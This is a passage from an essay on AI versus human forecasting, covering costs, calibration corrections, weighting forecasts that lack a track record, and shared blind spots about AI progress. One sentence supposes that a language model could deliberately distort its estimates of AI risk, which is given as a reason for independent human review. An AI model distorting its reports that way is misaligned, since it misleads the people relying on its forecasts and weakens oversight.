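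AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes about a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organization can therefore afford AI forecasts on hundreds of possibilities that it would never pay people to consider.

Calibration is one of the easier things to fix in a machine. *AIA Forecaster* lists a statistical correction for language models' biases among the main parts of its method. Unlike a human expert, a fixed program can't adjust its forecasts in anticipation of the correction, and it can answer thousands of questions to build the track record required for one. Short calibration courses seem mainly to lower people's confidence, so a formula can make much of the same adjustment to a machine's forecasts.

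Developers can also give a program far more practice than any person gets. They supply information from before some past event, ask for a forecast, compare it with the outcome, then change the program's instructions and try again. A person who has learned the outcome can't forecast it afresh. However, a language model may have memorized the outcome during training. Tests on future events avoid this problem, but developers have to wait for the results, as human forecasters do.

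### What people might still need calibration for

Someone still has to decide which questions to ask. Good Judgment considers this part of the forecaster's work, but ForecastBench and FutureEval don't test it, because the organizers supply the questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* adds that decision-makers have trouble using the probability of a single outcome and also need to know what would make that outcome more or less likely. But these needs are a weak argument for calibration training, because courses teach people to put probabilities on questions someone else has written, and no trial has shown that they learn to write better ones.

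Harford makes a broader case for keeping people involved. Working out a forecast can make experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together, a benefit they lose if they just receive a number. Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes provide some evidence for this benefit, finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. But the benefit comes from making and discussing forecasts, so people might get it without any calibration training.

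The need to judge an AI forecast without a track record is a stronger reason for training. For short-run questions, Metaculus could choose good bots from their past scores, and nobody had to guess which to trust. For the chance of a disaster by 2035, a company has no such scores. Suppose one AI system says 0.5%, another says 5%, and the company will take a precaution if the risk is above 1%. If it gives the first forecast a weight of *w*, the combined probability is

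*w* × 0.5% + (1 − *w*) × 5%.

This is below 1% only if *w* is more than about 89%, so the decision depends on whether someone can justify being that sure of the lower forecast. Asking a third AI system for the weight doesn't solve the problem, because its answer has no track record either.

People are often bad at judging how far to trust AI, as the experiments with chatbot answers showed. They can learn when an AI's confidence is misleading if they see the right answer after every judgment, but nobody gets that feedback on a forecast for 2035. So people do need good judgment, but that doesn't mean a calibration course would provide it.

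People may also have to check AI estimates of AI risk. A model's estimates could favor the company that built it, or the model could distort them deliberately. The same risks apply to language models that simulate expert panels. A human reviewer is useful mainly because she is independent of the system. She may not be more accurate, and people have a poor record on some questions about AI.

One Metaculus question was about how high bots would rank in one of the site's quarterly contests. The Pros gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 0.7%, and the bots gave it 81%. The Pros had relied too much on the bots' low ranking at the time. The bots hadn't found that ranking and were simply optimistic about AI, so they were right partly by luck. A miss like this changes the score by about 475 points, which in a season of 99 shared questions would by itself change the average by almost five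 points, far more than the Pros' lead in summer 2026.

People and machines may also share a blind spot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a failure, but some of the experts it consulted see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods, because advances in AI are correlated and several misses may amount to one piece of bad luck. Others suspect that starting from base rates, one of the best-supported techniques in the tournament trials, works badly in this field. If they are right, the technique could make both people and machines worse at forecasting AI.

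Changing an AI system's instructions doesn't seem to fix its forecasts. According to the institute's staff, a system told to assume that progress will be fast raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Someone who understood both AI and probability could notice this, because the estimates would be inconsistent with each other. But no published trial has tested whether calibration training makes people better at finding such errors.
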